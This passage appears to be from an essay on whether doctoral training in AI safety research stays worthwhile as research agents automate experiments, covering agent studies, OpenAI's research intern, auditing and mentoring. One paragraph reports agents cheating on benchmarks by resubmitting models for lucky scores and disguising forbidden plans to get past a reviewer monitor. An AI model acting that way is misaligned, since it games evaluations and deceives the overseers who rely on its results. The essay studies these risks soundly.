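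That condition is easy to miss in Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), because its title omits the paper's term "well-characterized". A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. At 30 minutes of training per attempt, five agents could try 150 methods in two days. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take three months. More agents could shorten the search if there were enough chips, but choosing the right experiments would matter much more.

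### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a fixed score. They gave the agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the results, and asked each paper's authors to grade the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it expects.

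Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who ran the study gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

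The agents failed because of poor judgment. Their first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried several ways of detecting unusual data without success and concluded that no such method could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

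Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent ran out of money in just over two days. The sample is still only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are also known, as they disclosed, for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence.

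The models are also no longer the latest. By 19 November, according to thezvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. Trainees need to know what agents will be unable to do in 2030, and the results only show agents' limits in mid-2026.

OpenAI's records fall between the two experiments. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

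People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain cases. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents rather than the number of researchers the agents could replace. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim is based on OpenAI's own metrics, and that the company's next goal is a system that can set its own research questions.

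These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the kinds of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of experimental research. Chen and colleagues automated much of the other two kinds after people had done the conceptual work. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for trainees who would only have run other people's experiments.

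### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

Supporters of training can reply that people will still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. If so, automation could make a trained researcher more valuable. Suppose choosing and judging make up 30% of the work on a project. If agents take over the rest, a person can complete 3.3 times as many projects, so each additional person with good judgment adds 3.3 times as much as before. If agents take over all but 3%, each additional person adds 33 times as much, but once agents can do that 3% too, an extra person adds almost nothing.

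Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a similar rise and fall in a 2025 talk to students, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. He expected extreme demand for the very best people before demand dropped to almost nothing. *Centaur Math* (2026), a blog post about mathematics, compares today's AI to a fairly good doctoral student who still needs direction and verification. It adds that in chess, a person and a computer together could beat either alone for only a short time.

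Nobody knows how long that period will last in safety research. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Someone already close to being a research lead can expect to benefit from the rise in demand, but a student who graduates in 2032 may enter the field after demand has fallen.

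Choosing questions calls for research taste, and a good doctorate teaches some of it. The agents' mistakes suggest that training should concentrate on deciding what evidence would settle a question and knowing when to abandon an approach. But a student who spends four years carrying out a supervisor's plan gets little practice at either. Universities would have to let students choose and drop projects much earlier.

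Checking the answers needs more specialised knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that people struggle to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. Some agents cheated even in the experiments with benchmarks, where a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating the monitor caught produced a method that the team reported, but it may have missed some.

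If an expert needed two hours to check each of the 1,601 methods, checking them all would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Automated research could therefore create a large demand for people who can tell good results from bad ones. Universities are well suited to train them, since doctoral students learn to find the weak step in a proof or an experiment, and practice on one another's work in seminars.

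AI may learn to do this checking as well. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer was right never to accept a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. If an automatic reviewer became reliable, companies could use its verdicts to train better research agents, and people would lose their advantage at checking and choosing at about the same time.

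### Whether AI help makes training faster

AI could also help the trainees. A beginner who can ask a model why an experiment crashed may avoid waiting days for a colleague. At OpenAI, attendance fell this year at sessions where several teams helped researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding its sessions. This suggests that people now solve more of these problems with AI, though it doesn't show that they learn more.

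Sohl-Dickstein told students to force themselves to use AI tools for brainstorming, coding, analysis and feedback on their writing. He thought getting good work from a model was surprisingly similar to getting it from a graduate student, because in both cases the supervisor has to set a clear task at the right level of detail. Professors learn this over many years of supervising, but most students rarely get to practise it. A university could give first-year students a few agents to supervise and have a professor review the students' instructions as well as the results.

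He also warned that a student might spend two years on a project that someone starting at the end of those years could finish in three days. Students could avoid this by choosing shorter projects in larger collaborations, but he thought that would discourage open-ended exploration. The two years might still be worthwhile if they taught the student how to judge the three-day version.

Faster training would greatly strengthen the case for a doctorate. If AI tools let someone learn as much in three years as in five, the improvement needed to justify the doctorate at a median deadline of three years would fall from 2.5 times to 1.7 times. But AI that only speeds up everyone's research doesn't change the comparison, because it helps the person who skipped the doctorate just as much.

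Neither OpenAI's figures nor Sohl-Dickstein's advice measures learning. A fellowship could measure it by asking half its fellows to work without AI agents for the first four weeks, then giving everyone the same research problems, with and without the agents. With 120 fellows, the size of the Summer 2026 MATS programme, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Reviewers should score the fellows' choice of experiments as well as their finished work, since a beginner who relies on AI might produce better work while learning less.

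### People from outside the companies

Even if AI systems did all of a company's safety research, outsiders would want somebody else to check it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. If copies of a model tend to miss the same errors, those errors could get through every stage. Outside auditors could use another company's model, but somebody would still have to decide which model to trust and what to ask it.

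Kirgis and colleagues did this kind of checking. Their team, led from Princeton with members at other universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the claim that AI can take over research. They published expert reviews and most of their records so that others could challenge their interpretation. Each run had $3,000 of model credit, which many research groups can afford.

Auditing AI companies takes people who can design fair tests, understand statistics and resist pressure from the company they are examining. Universities can teach test design and statistics, and secure academic posts help auditors resist pressure. But auditors also need access, and thezvi described OpenAI's new outside evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

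Auditing alone wouldn't justify training thousands of researchers. If ten companies each had five outside evaluators at all times, that would take 50 people, most of them experienced. But auditing is a good reason to protect a small independent group even if AI does everything else, because a company can't replace that group with its own model without giving up the independence.

### Losing the tasks that beginners learn from

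Beginners often start with the work that agents do best, such as repairing code, running experiments and reading the literature. A supervisor in a hurry can now give those tasks to an agent for a few dollars an hour. The student then misses the practice that would have led to harder work, and the supervisor has less reason to take a student. The first reader predicted this problem with finding mentors.

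In the earlier example of 100 research leads with three learners each, the number of leads grew by 19% a year. If agents replaced two of every three learners, growth would fall to about 7%. The leads would get more done at first, but the field would have far fewer experienced people by the time it needed them to check the agents' work. This harm matters most if the deadline is distant, because the field will have little need for the leads it didn't train if AI can do the whole job by 2030.

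Universities can protect beginners better than companies can, because teaching is part of their purpose. But a professor who pays students from a research grant is still under pressure to produce results, and may prefer AI agents. A fellowship paid directly to the student removes some of that pressure, because the professor doesn't have to show that the student is the cheapest way to run an experiment.

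Agents could also give beginners a new way to practise. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents described every method before seeing its score. A student could read 20 such descriptions in a week, predict which methods would work and then look up the results. Learning as many lessons from their own experiments might take years. The exercise would teach only the kind of judgment a benchmark can score, so students would still need a supervisor to tell them when the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing.
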